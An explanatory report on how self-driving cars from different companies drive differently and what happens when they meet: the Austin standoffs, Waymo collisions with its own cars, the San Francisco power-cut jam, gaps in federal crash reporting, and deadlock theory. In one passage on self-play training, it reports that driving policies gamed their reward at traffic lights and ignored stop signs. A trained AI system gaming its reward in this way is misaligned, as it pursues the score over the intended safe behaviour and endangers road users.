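# Safety of mixed fleets of self-driving cars with different driving policies

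## Why do self-driving cars from different companies drive differently?

A self-driving car is a car that can complete a trip with no human at the controls. The hardware and software that drive it make up its automated driving system, or ADS. In late 2026 the most visible self-driving cars are robotaxis, which passengers hail with a phone app. Several companies run robotaxis, most with their own ADS, and their cars share the same streets in a growing number of cities.

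Most research on how self-driving cars interact with others on the road concerns mixed traffic, in which self-driving cars drive among humans. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) surveys the methods for simulating it. A mixed fleet consists of self-driving cars that run different software and encounter each other. A human driver who faces a hesitant car can wave it through or lose patience and drive around it, but two self-driving cars have only the behavior that their developers wrote or trained into them. Since a company usually puts much the same software in all its cars, a behavior that causes trouble on one narrow street can cause it on every similar street in the service area.

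### Who shares the streets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported more than 500,000 paid Waymo trips a week in June, with 3,500 vehicles in 11 cities. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026) counted roughly 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas by October. Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five of its markets, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

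Tesla offers rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026). In September, it introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Cybercab registrations are growing fast, but riders had logged only 518 of the cars on the state register by late November, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026), so the register is a poor guide to how many are in service. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, after offering free rides there and in San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to FOX 4's *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* (2026).

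The overlap is clearest in Austin. Waymo has sold rides there since March 2025 and Zoox's cars arrived in March 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). Tesla started in June 2025. Las Vegas may soon have as much overlap. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved driverless services in surrounding Clark County by Tesla, with up to 5,000 cars in the first year, and by Waymo and Aviari, with up to 1,000 each. Outside the United States, the best-known companies are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide sell rides in cities across Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to Axios.

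### How an ADS decides what to do

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second. For example, a car might be waiting on a side street to turn onto a main road.

1. **Perceive.** The system uses its sensors to work out what is around the car: a van on the main road, 70 meters away, moving at 50 km/h.
2. **Predict.** It estimates where each of those road users will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably keep its speed, but it might slow down to turn.
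3. **Plan.** It chooses a path and a speed, such as "go now" or "stay until the van has passed".
4. **Control.** It converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that chooses what the car does next, given what the system perceives and predicts. Some developers train one large neural network to do most of the perceiving, predicting and choosing. These systems have no separate policy component, but they still choose what the car does.

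Differences between companies can enter at any step. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light (Fortune, 2026). Two cars at the same junction may therefore start from different estimates of where the van is. Even if both estimates are exactly right, one car can go while the other waits, because of how their developers made their policies.

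### Where the habits come from

The oldest method is to write rules by hand. A classic example is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following another car, which traffic simulators still use. At its center is a desired gap to the car in front:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is the gap at standstill, v the car's own speed, T the time gap it should keep to the car ahead, Δv the speed at which it is closing in on that car, a its maximum acceleration and b the braking its designer considers comfortable. When both cars hold the same speed, Δv is zero and the last term drops out. At 15 meters per second (54 km/h), with a standstill gap of 2 meters, a T of 1 second gives a desired gap of 17 meters, and a T of 2 seconds gives 32 meters. An engineer sets T directly and can check its value later, but Rahmani and colleagues point out that such rules do poorly at reproducing the variety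 of real driving.

A second method is imitation. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, developers collect a large number N of recorded moments, each pairing a situation s with the action a that an expert driver took. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to make the average error as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where π_θ(sᵢ) is the action the policy would take and ℓ measures how far that is from the expert's. Nobody types in a following distance. The policy picks up whatever distance the recorded drivers kept, along with their other habits, good and bad. It is weakest where the recordings are thin. In one test in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a cloned policy kept to its straight-ahead plan while the car in front slowed to a stop, and ran into the back of it. The moments just before such a stop were too rare in the training data.

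The same network avoided the crash after its developers trained it with self-play. It slowed, then steered around the stopped car. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in simulation and a formula scores the results, for example with points for progress and penalties for collisions. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. According to *CounterPlay* (2026), a system named Gigaflow learned to drive this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, with no human examples.

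How a trained policy drives depends heavily on what its designers reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the Gigaflow approach to train policies on a real city's map. The policies had no incentive to stop at stop signs and found ways to game the reward at traffic lights. Such policies can also drift away from human driving and then fail to coordinate safely with people, a weakness that *SPACeR* (2025) sets out to fix.

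Reinforcement learning also makes it easy to adjust how cautiously a car drives. In Gigaflow's training, each simulated car received its own weights for the items in the score, and the network learned to drive according to them. After training, a company can choose how cautious or assertive the same network is by changing the score weights it receives. Sisask and colleagues confirmed that this technique gives the intended range of driving styles.

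### Putting numbers on assertiveness

Assertiveness is how readily a policy takes a contested space, and yielding means leaving that space to the other car. The risk a policy accepts is the margin it leaves when it does go, for example the seconds between its car clearing a spot and the next car reaching it. All of this shows up in choices that an observer can measure:

| Choice | What to measure |
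|---|---|
| Entering or crossing a stream of traffic | Smallest accepted gap, in seconds |
| Following | Time headway: distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed |
| Setting off in a queue | Delay after the car ahead moves |
| Creeping at a junction | Distance past the stop line before the way is clear |
| Speed | km/h over the limit |
| A blocked street | Whether the car reverses, how soon and how far |
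| Getting help | Time at a standstill before the ADS calls remote assistance, a human who can advise it from an operations center |

A self-driving car can be extremely cautious by one measure and close to ordinary by another, which a single label such as "timid" would hide. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 runs in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, followed a car that set off, cruised and then braked to a stop. Autoware never hit the car ahead. Its smallest headway while cruising had a median of 8.5 seconds, or about 118 meters at 50 km/h, and every run fell in the zone that the assessment labels "ultra-conservative". But when the car ahead set off, Autoware followed after a median of 2.0 seconds, on the line between "conservative" and "normal". On a busy road, the long headway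 would leave a lot of space for other cars to cut into.

Reversing rarely comes up in discussions of driving style, though it matters on narrow streets. In an October 2026 standoff in Austin, a Cybercab tried to back up while a Waymo kept edging forward, according to a 快科技 report citing the person who filmed it.

### Two cars and the same traffic

Suppose the smallest gap in traffic that car A accepts is 4 seconds, and car B's is 6. Each waits to pull out of the same side street, and the gaps on the main road are 3, 5, 2, 4.5, 3 and 7 seconds, in that order. Car A takes the second gap after waiting 3 seconds, while car B waits 17.5 seconds for the sixth.

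How typical is that? Assume that cars on the main road arrive at random, at an average rate of q per second. A gap then lasts longer than a threshold τ with probability e^(−qτ), and a waiting car rejects e^(qτ) − 1 gaps on average before a suitable one comes. Multiplying by the average length of a rejected gap gives the mean wait:

W = (e^(qτ) − 1)/q − τ

| Main-road traffic, both directions | Mean wait, car A (τ = 4 s) | Mean wait, car B (τ = 6 s) |
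|---|---|---|
| 720 cars an hour | 2.1 s | 5.6 s |
| 1,200 cars an hour | 4.4 s | 13.2 s |
| 1,800 cars an hour | 8.8 s | 32.2 s |

Real traffic comes in bunches, so the exact figures would differ, but the pattern matters more. If the turn takes 3 seconds, car A leaves a margin of at least 1 second and car B at least 3. For those 2 extra seconds of margin, car B waits about 3.5 seconds longer in light traffic and over 23 seconds longer in heavy traffic. A company that tests on quiet streets might see no reason to accept gaps shorter than 6 seconds, while one that works in a dense city center will feel pressure to do so.

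Neither threshold is a malfunction, but problems can start when the two cars share a road. If car A is behind car B on the side street, it has to wait until car B goes. Or suppose a third car is 5 seconds away on the main road, and its prediction software was trained mostly on cars like B. It will predict that the car at the junction will wait. If that car is an A, it will pull out, and the third car will brake later than it could have.

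### What is known about real fleets

Direct comparisons between companies are scarce. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compares Waymo's cars with those of Lyft, a ride-hailing company that once developed its own ADS, at junctions without traffic lights. Waymo's cars drove at speeds similar to those of human drivers, and sometimes higher. Lyft's cars drove more gently and uniformly, and were overly cautious according to the study, which might make them hard for human drivers to predict. This is evidence that the two companies' cars drove differently, but it is of little use for understanding the fleets of 2026 because Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021.

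Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described cars in San Francisco that had long waited politely at stop signs and now set off briskly, changed lanes in a tunnel and accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the hood. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the change was deliberate. He said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Cars that are too passive become disruptive. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck crosses the line, and Waymo's cars now do too.

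The rest of the report is mostly anecdote, and some of it may have nothing to do with assertiveness. For example, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, which could have been a mistake. Waymo also reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, but that figure does not separate the miles driven before the change from those driven after it. Bindley does establish that a company deliberately changed its fleet's driving style through software updates, for business reasons as well as for traffic flow. Researchers' general descriptions of self-driving cars do not yet reflect this change. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a study of how human drivers move in ahead of Waymo's cars, still assumes that self-driving cars keep large headways and never accelerate to contest a gap.

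Tesla lets its customers choose. The choice belongs to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells for private cars and which requires an attentive human driver, so it is driver assistance rather than an ADS in the sense above. It is still the clearest public case of driving style as a setting. An early test version had profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive, and the latter two allowed rolling stops, which are illegal, as InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported. Later versions let drivers set how far over the limit the car should go. Tesla removed that control in October 2025 and put five fixed profiles in its place, as a columnist at Electrek (2026) complained. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes them as follows:

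- Sloth, the default, drives under the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
- Standard drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry is faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max is faster still, again with more lane changes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about the Mad Max driving profile that same month, after drivers posted that it exceeded speed limits. The agency stressed that the driver remains fully responsible, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). NHTSA had just opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), that investigation began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and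 23 injuries. Those reports concern the system as a whole, so they cannot show that one profile is more dangerous than another.

A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla Full Self-Driving, now marketed in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, around Brussels in September 2026. The system sped in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*), and attempted illegal passes of cyclists (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*).

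### How little companies publish

Tesla's manual gives no speeds or distances for the five profiles. In the manual for another model, Sloth drives "at or below" the limit instead of under it. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit, and the profiles' behavior changes from one update to the next, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report on Tesla's head of AI ruling out a return of the old speed control. The manual covers cars with a driver, so it doesn't show how Tesla sets up its robotaxis.

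Waymo also gives no numbers to define "confidently assertive," and Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking. Companies have been reluctant to share even much simpler facts. The size of Tesla's Texas fleet became public only in May 2026, when a new state rule required registration. Tesla had 42 cars there and Waymo had 577, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Some of the most useful data goes unreported. Tesla's onboard safety monitors sometimes take the wheel when a car cannot merge back into traffic. These interventions are direct evidence of how the driving policy handles gaps, but they fall outside the reporting framework that covers Waymo's driverless service, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

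Permits do not supply the missing information about driving policies. The Nevada Transportation Authority requires crash reports, inspection records, insurance and a 24-hour contact for first responders, and companies need its approval before they change their "operating parameters". Its announcement does not define that phrase, and does not mention any duty to disclose the gaps in traffic that cars will accept or the following distances they keep. Rival developers have no more access to this information than the public does, so when a Zoox meets a Waymo, its software has to infer from the Waymo's movements how the Waymo will behave.

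## What has happened when driverless cars have met on the road?

Most public evidence about encounters between different companies' driverless cars is videos and photographs that passengers and bystanders have posted online. The three most detailed cases, two standoffs and a near miss, happened in Austin in 2026, and nobody reported a collision or an injury in any of them. There is better evidence of problems between cars of the same company, mainly because Waymo has confirmed some of them. Federal crash data, which should be the best source, don't label crashes between two automated cars.

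### Three encounters in Austin

The near miss came first. On February 9, 2026, an influencer who goes by TslaChan posted a video from a ride in a driverless Tesla. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that the video shows a Waymo apparently crossing the yellow lines as it turns onto the road, and the oncoming Tesla swerving away from it. TslaChan wrote that the Waymo had come out at "a steeper angle than expected" and that the Tesla had saved its passengers. Waymo had not commented when the article appeared. The Waymo may well have cut across the Tesla's path, but the swerve does not prove that the cars would have crashed, since a cautious driving policy will also swerve for a car that would have missed it.

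On October 26, Herger (2026) posted a video of the three-way standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab in *First Robotaxi Triell*, crediting it to pedestrians. 快科技 reported the next day that the street was narrow, with cars parked along both sides. The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on, and the Cybercab got caught in the jam. The Cybercab tried to back up for the advancing Waymo. It went back and forth several times without clearing the way, according to the person who filmed it. Neither account describes what the Zoox did, how long the cars were stuck or how they got free. 快科技 blames the lack of any way for rival systems to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but the video might look much the same if one of the cars had misjudged the width of the gap or stopped to wait for remote help.

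On November 3, a passenger named Chase Dowling posted a photograph from inside a Cybercab that had stopped nose to nose with a Waymo. He wrote that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane just as a second Waymo came up behind him. According to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), a later photograph from the street shows the Cybercab boxed in between the two Waymos. The article quotes no response from either company.

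If Dowling is right about the lane, this standoff began with an ordinary driving error that would have blocked a human driver too. The Waymo behind him made the error harder to undo, because the Cybercab no longer had room to back up. Differences in assertiveness may have had little to do with the standoff. The October standoff is more likely to have been a clash of driving policies, since no car in it seems to have broken a traffic rule.

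### What the footage leaves out

Bystanders usually start filming once something has gone wrong, so their videos often miss the moves that led to a standoff. The videos also don't show why a car is standing still. It may have predicted that the other car would go, failed to find a path it considered safe, or handed the decision to a remote assistant. The companies' logs would show which of these happened, but the press coverage of the three Austin cases doesn't cite any logs.

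The people who post and report these clips also favor certain companies. TslaChan's post reads as praise for Tesla, and EVwire, which published Alvarez's article, openly roots for most robotaxi companies.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how many meetings went smoothly. Waymo has about 250 cars in Austin, according to 快科技, and Tesla's fleet there is growing, so their cars probably pass each other many times a day. People rarely post videos of cars passing without incident. Three published cases in a year show that these encounters can go wrong, but they are not enough to estimate how often, because trouble could be very rare or few people with a camera may have been there to see it.

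### Waymo against Waymo

Problems also occur between cars with the same software, so differences between policies are not the only cause. Waymo's cars have repeatedly blocked each other, and some have collided.

The best-known case happened in San Francisco on December 6, 2025. Two Waymos without passengers touched at low speed on a dead-end street and stopped, which blocked a third Waymo and a resident who had just driven out of his garage. Waymo confirmed the collision, according to *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025). The company said the cars touched during a multi-point turn on a congested street, and that its roadside staff drove both back to the depot.

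The details remain unclear, even with a statement from the company. The viral video shows only the aftermath. Zhou inferred from it that one Waymo had been pulling out of a driveway when the two cars touched. Landymore, in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, thought that one had been turning around when the other ran into it. He also reported that Waymo had told the San Francisco Chronicle that both cars had been trying to turn around. A second video shows a man in a high-visibility vest, apparently a Waymo employee, climbing into the car that stood across the street and backing it up manually. The other car then drove off by itself and stopped again. It is unknown how long the street was blocked, according to CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon*.

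Landymore connected the collision to Waymo's recent decision to make its cars more assertive. The timing fits, but a bump during a tight turn is weak evidence that the change was responsible. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, gave Zhou nearly the opposite explanation. He said automated cars rely on rigid rules, and too much caution can lead to indecision or small bumps when several of them meet. Neither explanation can be checked without the cars' logs.

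An earlier collision is even less well documented. *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* (Juurikas, 2025) reports that one Waymo hit another in a parking lot at the Phoenix airport on July 30, 2025. The source was a Reddit video, and Juurikas had no statement from the company. There were reportedly no passengers. Juurikas noted that Waymos had been known to get stuck facing each other in depots and sometimes on streets, but that a remote operator usually resolved the problem before the cars touched.

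Zhou also describes two standoffs from 2024. In a video from that November, two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van in San Francisco. A third, coming the other way, has stopped partway through passing the van, and a fourth is waiting behind the third. In April, six Waymos blocked the way onto a freeway ramp, and human drivers got out and moved traffic cones to get past.

Robotaxis also meet sidewalk delivery robots, which cross streets at the corners. TechCrunch reported that a Waymo turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed in December 2024. Staff can steer such robots remotely, so the collision may not have been between two automated systems.

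### When a whole fleet stops

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across part of the city. Many Waymos stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis in several places.

Three days later, Waymo explained the cause in a blog post, which Smith quotes. Its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up and some cars had to wait. Allison Drutchas, an attorney for Waymo, later said that the usual safety measure had been counterproductive, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*.

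An example shows why a company might not be ready for this. Suppose it runs 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 10 cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so a team of 20 assistants will almost always be enough. Now suppose a power cut makes 200 cars request help within the same minute. If each request takes one minute to answer, the last car waits about 10 minutes, and by then other cars have reached dark signals and joined the queue. The calculation for an ordinary day fails here because the cars no longer need help independently, since they run the same software and the same event has triggered the same request in all of them.

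Smith wrote most of his analysis before Waymo gave its explanation, and he considered several possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or their software might have rejected the assistants' recommendations. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle, which could make delays compound. Waymo's explanation fits this last cause best. It doesn't rule out lost connections, because the power cut also disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios.

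Smith also pointed out that robotaxis blocking one another have to be freed in the right order, which is difficult if the company's remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. Another problem is the assumption that a stopped car is safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. In his view, a system that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one robotaxi companies claim.

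Waymo responded by making the request for confirmation optional. Drutchas said the company can now identify areas or times in which the extra caution does more harm than good, and let cars proceed without an answer in those cases. The uniformity that spread the failure also helps with the repair, because one such change can reach every car in the fleet.

Waymos can also get stuck together without a power cut. In November 2026, a Tesla driver in San Francisco came across 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street (Herger, 2026, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*). According to Herger, the van was double-parked and the cars would not cross the double solid line to get around it. Waymo had said a year earlier that its cars had started crossing such lines to pass stopped trucks, so perhaps some detail of this street ruled it out. Each car that arrived made the same choice as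 the one before it. Zoox has had a smaller problem of this type in Las Vegas, where several of its cars got stuck in an area blocked by police activity. A Zoox safety director said in the Axios report that freeing them took about 10 minutes, even with remote assistance.

A street with cars from several companies should be less exposed to failures like these, because a rival's car may not need confirmation at a dark signal, or may drive around the van. The advantage is limited, since a row of stopped Waymos will also block a Zoox.

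### What the federal crash data record

Since 2021, US companies have had to report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. Under it, a "crash" requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated system must also have been in use at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

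Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that send someone to a hospital, set off an airbag or require a tow truck. They report lesser ones monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a report is still necessary if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. Applied to the cases above, these rules give the following results:

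| Encounter | Contact | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla swerves away from Waymo, Austin, February 2026 | None reported | No |
| Waymo, Zoox and Cybercab, Austin, October 2026 | None reported | No |
| Cybercab between two Waymos, Austin, November 2026 | None reported | No |
| Stopped Waymos during the San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | None reported | No |
| Two Waymos on a dead-end street, San Francisco, December 2025 | Minor | Yes, if it caused any damage |
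| Two Waymos in a parking lot, Phoenix, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, if it caused any damage and the lot counts as a public road |

Companies did not have to report any of the cross-company encounters to NHTSA. The agency can still investigate such events if it learns of them another way. When it opened an investigation of Waymo in 2024, it had 22 incidents on file, 17 of which were crashes. NHTSA said the other five came from public sources. It may therefore depend on online videos to learn of standoffs.

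Collisions do enter the database, but it is hard to tell which involved a second automated car. The options for the form's "Crash With" field, listed in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), include passenger car, SUV, bus, cyclist and animal, but not automated vehicle or delivery robot. A Waymo that hit a Zoox would probably be recorded as having hit a passenger car or a van.

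The written description of the crash could supply the missing information, but it often gives little detail. In one report from October 2025, someone alleged that a Waymo in San Francisco had contributed to a collision between two other vehicles by stopping in its lane before changing lanes. In the published description, NHTSA refers to the other vehicles as "two SUVs" and withholds the day and the road. Companies may also ask the agency to keep parts of the description confidential.

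There is an indirect method. If a Waymo and a Zoox collided, both companies might file a report, and the two reports could then be matched. NHTSA gives each incident an identifier for this purpose, and since 2023 the form has had a field for other companies that should be reporting the same crash. But several things can go wrong with the matching:

- Public records give only the month of a crash, and the agency may withhold the address.
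- A company may leave the report to another company, as long as it makes sure that one exists. A crash between two fleets could therefore appear only once.
- When a company knows that a rival has already reported the crash, NHTSA merely "encourages" it to cite that report.
- Two companies can report the same car, for example its manufacturer and the operator of its automated system. A match does not prove that two automated cars were involved.

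Nobody appears to have published a count of crashes between two companies' automated cars, and no confirmed case has turned up in press coverage. This is only weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because of how the data are organized. Zhou examined the more than 1,400 crashes that Waymo reported between July 2021 and November 2025 and also found no way to separate collisions with human drivers from collisions with other automated vehicles.

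There is at least one official record of a crash between two cars from the same fleet. Waymo (2025) mentions a single federal report, number 30270-9987, involving two of its own vehicles, one of which was in a valid parking space at the time. Waymo's note gives no date or place, so it is unclear whether the crash is connected to the Phoenix video.

Researchers who use the data for other purposes have also found them difficult. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, analyzed the reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records and then about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes on public roads, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Only 22% were serious enough that a person would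 probably have reported them to the police. Of these, Waymo accounted for 89, Cruise (a robotaxi company that has since closed) for 50, and Zoox for 10. Companies do not have to disclose how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

### Waymo's record, for scale

Standoffs are a small part of the overall safety record. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. In Austin, where all three cross-company encounters took place, the injury crash rate was 84% lower over 21 million miles.

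These are the company's own calculations, but the IIHS independently arrived at a similar figure. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS data end in 2024, before reporters noticed that Waymo's cars had become more assertive.

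The crashes that remain depend heavily on other drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404. The difference is much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by the other driver. If robotaxis replaced many of those drivers, Waymo's cars might be hit from behind less often, although this would depend on how well the robotaxis predicted when a Waymo would brake.

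Waymo's record cannot yet show whether encounters between different companies' robotaxis are more dangerous than ordinary traffic. Its crash rate implies about 180 injury crashes in total. Suppose that one in every 200 vehicles around a Waymo had been another company's robotaxi, which is surely too high for most of this period, and that a Waymo was as likely to hit a given robotaxi as any other vehicle. Only about one of the 180 crashes would then have involved another company's robotaxi. If these encounters were twice as dangerous, the expected number would be about two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

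Waymo's comparison also leaves out every crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. The company excludes these crashes to make the comparison fairer, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. But driving policies can clash when a car brakes or swerves unexpectedly and the vehicles around it hit each other. The October 2025 collision between two SUVs, to which a stopping Waymo allegedly contributed, is in the federal database but not in the comparison.

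## Why do two careful cars get stuck, and does it pay to be assertive?

Two cars can each follow a sensible rule and still block each other, because the rules may be incompatible. Such standoffs usually don't cause crashes, so crash records are little help in understanding them. A diagram and some game theory explain much of the problem and also show why a company might want its cars to be less patient than the cars they meet.

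### Cars that wait in a circle

Suppose two self-driving cars approach a junction from opposite directions, one going straight and the other about to turn left across its path. The car going straight detects the turn and stops to let the other pass, but the turning car also stops to let it pass. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce deadlock, a state in which each car in a group waits for another in the group, so none of them moves.

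A wait-for graph makes deadlocks easy to recognize. Draw a dot for each car and an arrow from each waiting car to the car it waits for. A closed loop of arrows is a deadlock:

- Two cars at a junction: A → B → A (deadlock)
- Four cars at a four-way stop: A → B → C → D → A (deadlock)
- A line of cars behind a parked van: C → B → A → van (no deadlock)

The 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street were a line of the last kind. The first waited for the van, each of the others waited for the car in front, and the whole line could go once the van left. A loop clears only if one of its cars does something different, either by itself or because a remote assistant tells it to.

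A stopped car doesn't show which car it is waiting for, so Cheng and colleagues infer the arrows from movement. They draw an arrow from car A to car B if A has stood still for a minimum time and A's path before it stopped conflicts with B's predicted path. A car that has stopped to wait for remote help could meet both conditions, so the method may count some standoffs that have another cause.

Deadlock is an old problem in computing, where programs compete for memory or files. It requires four conditions, and all of them can occur on a street:

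1. Only one car at a time can use the contested space.
2. Each car holds some space while it waits for more.
3. Nobody can take space away from a car that occupies it.
4. The waiting forms a loop.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. A driver who stays out of a junction until the exit is clear removes the second, and one who backs up removes the third. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a proposal for detecting and resolving deadlocks at junctions, describes recovery similarly: the cars have to break the tie, or at least one has to back off. It also lists causes that have little to do with driving style. A car may stop in the wrong place because its positioning failed, or two cars may enter a long single-track lane from opposite ends before their sensors can detect each other. The October standoff in Austin may have started like that.

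### Cars that move and get nowhere

In a livelock, the cars keep moving but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Suppose two cars have stopped nose to nose, and both follow the rule "wait 2 seconds, then go, but brake if the other car moves". Both set off after 2 seconds, detect each other's movement and brake. They will repeat this for as long as their timers stay in sync. Cars with identical software are most at risk of this kind of livelock. If one car waited 2 seconds and the other 3, the first would go and the second would stay put.

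Cars with different software can get into a livelock in other ways. Suppose car A backs up whenever car B advances, and car B stops whenever it detects a car reversing. A reverses, so B stops. A then treats the stop as an offer to go first and drives forward. Since A is no longer reversing, B advances again, and A backs up again. The Cybercab that went back and forth in Austin without clearing the way could have been in a loop like this, though the published accounts don't establish it. The method of Cheng and colleagues would miss this kind of loop because it draws arrows only from stationary cars.

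### Predicting a machine from human examples

A self-driving car bases its decision to go partly on a prediction of what the other car will do, and prediction software learns mostly from recordings of human drivers. When two people stop for each other, one usually loses patience after a few seconds and goes, so software trained on these recordings may predict that a car that has been stopped for five seconds is about to move. If both cars run software trained this way, each can keep waiting because it predicts that the other is about to go.

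Some evidence suggests that people, at least, find automated cars harder to read. In a merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers spent significantly more time looking at an automated car than at one with a human driver. Collisions were also more frequent with the automated car, but that difference was not statistically significant.

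Drivers also respond differently to different types of automated car. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 50 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator dealt with three automated cars at a junction. One always yielded, one never yielded, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. In one scenario, when the automated car went first, people braked for the yielding car and the human-like car but accelerated toward the one that never yielded, apparently because it would soon be out of the way.

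Prediction errors also grow as a car plans further ahead, because each predicted position builds on the one before. Suppose a car predicts that another car will hold its speed, but the other car is braking gently, at 0.5 m/s². The predicted position is wrong by 0.25 meters after 1 second, 2.25 meters after 3 seconds and 6.25 meters after 5 seconds, which is longer than most cars.

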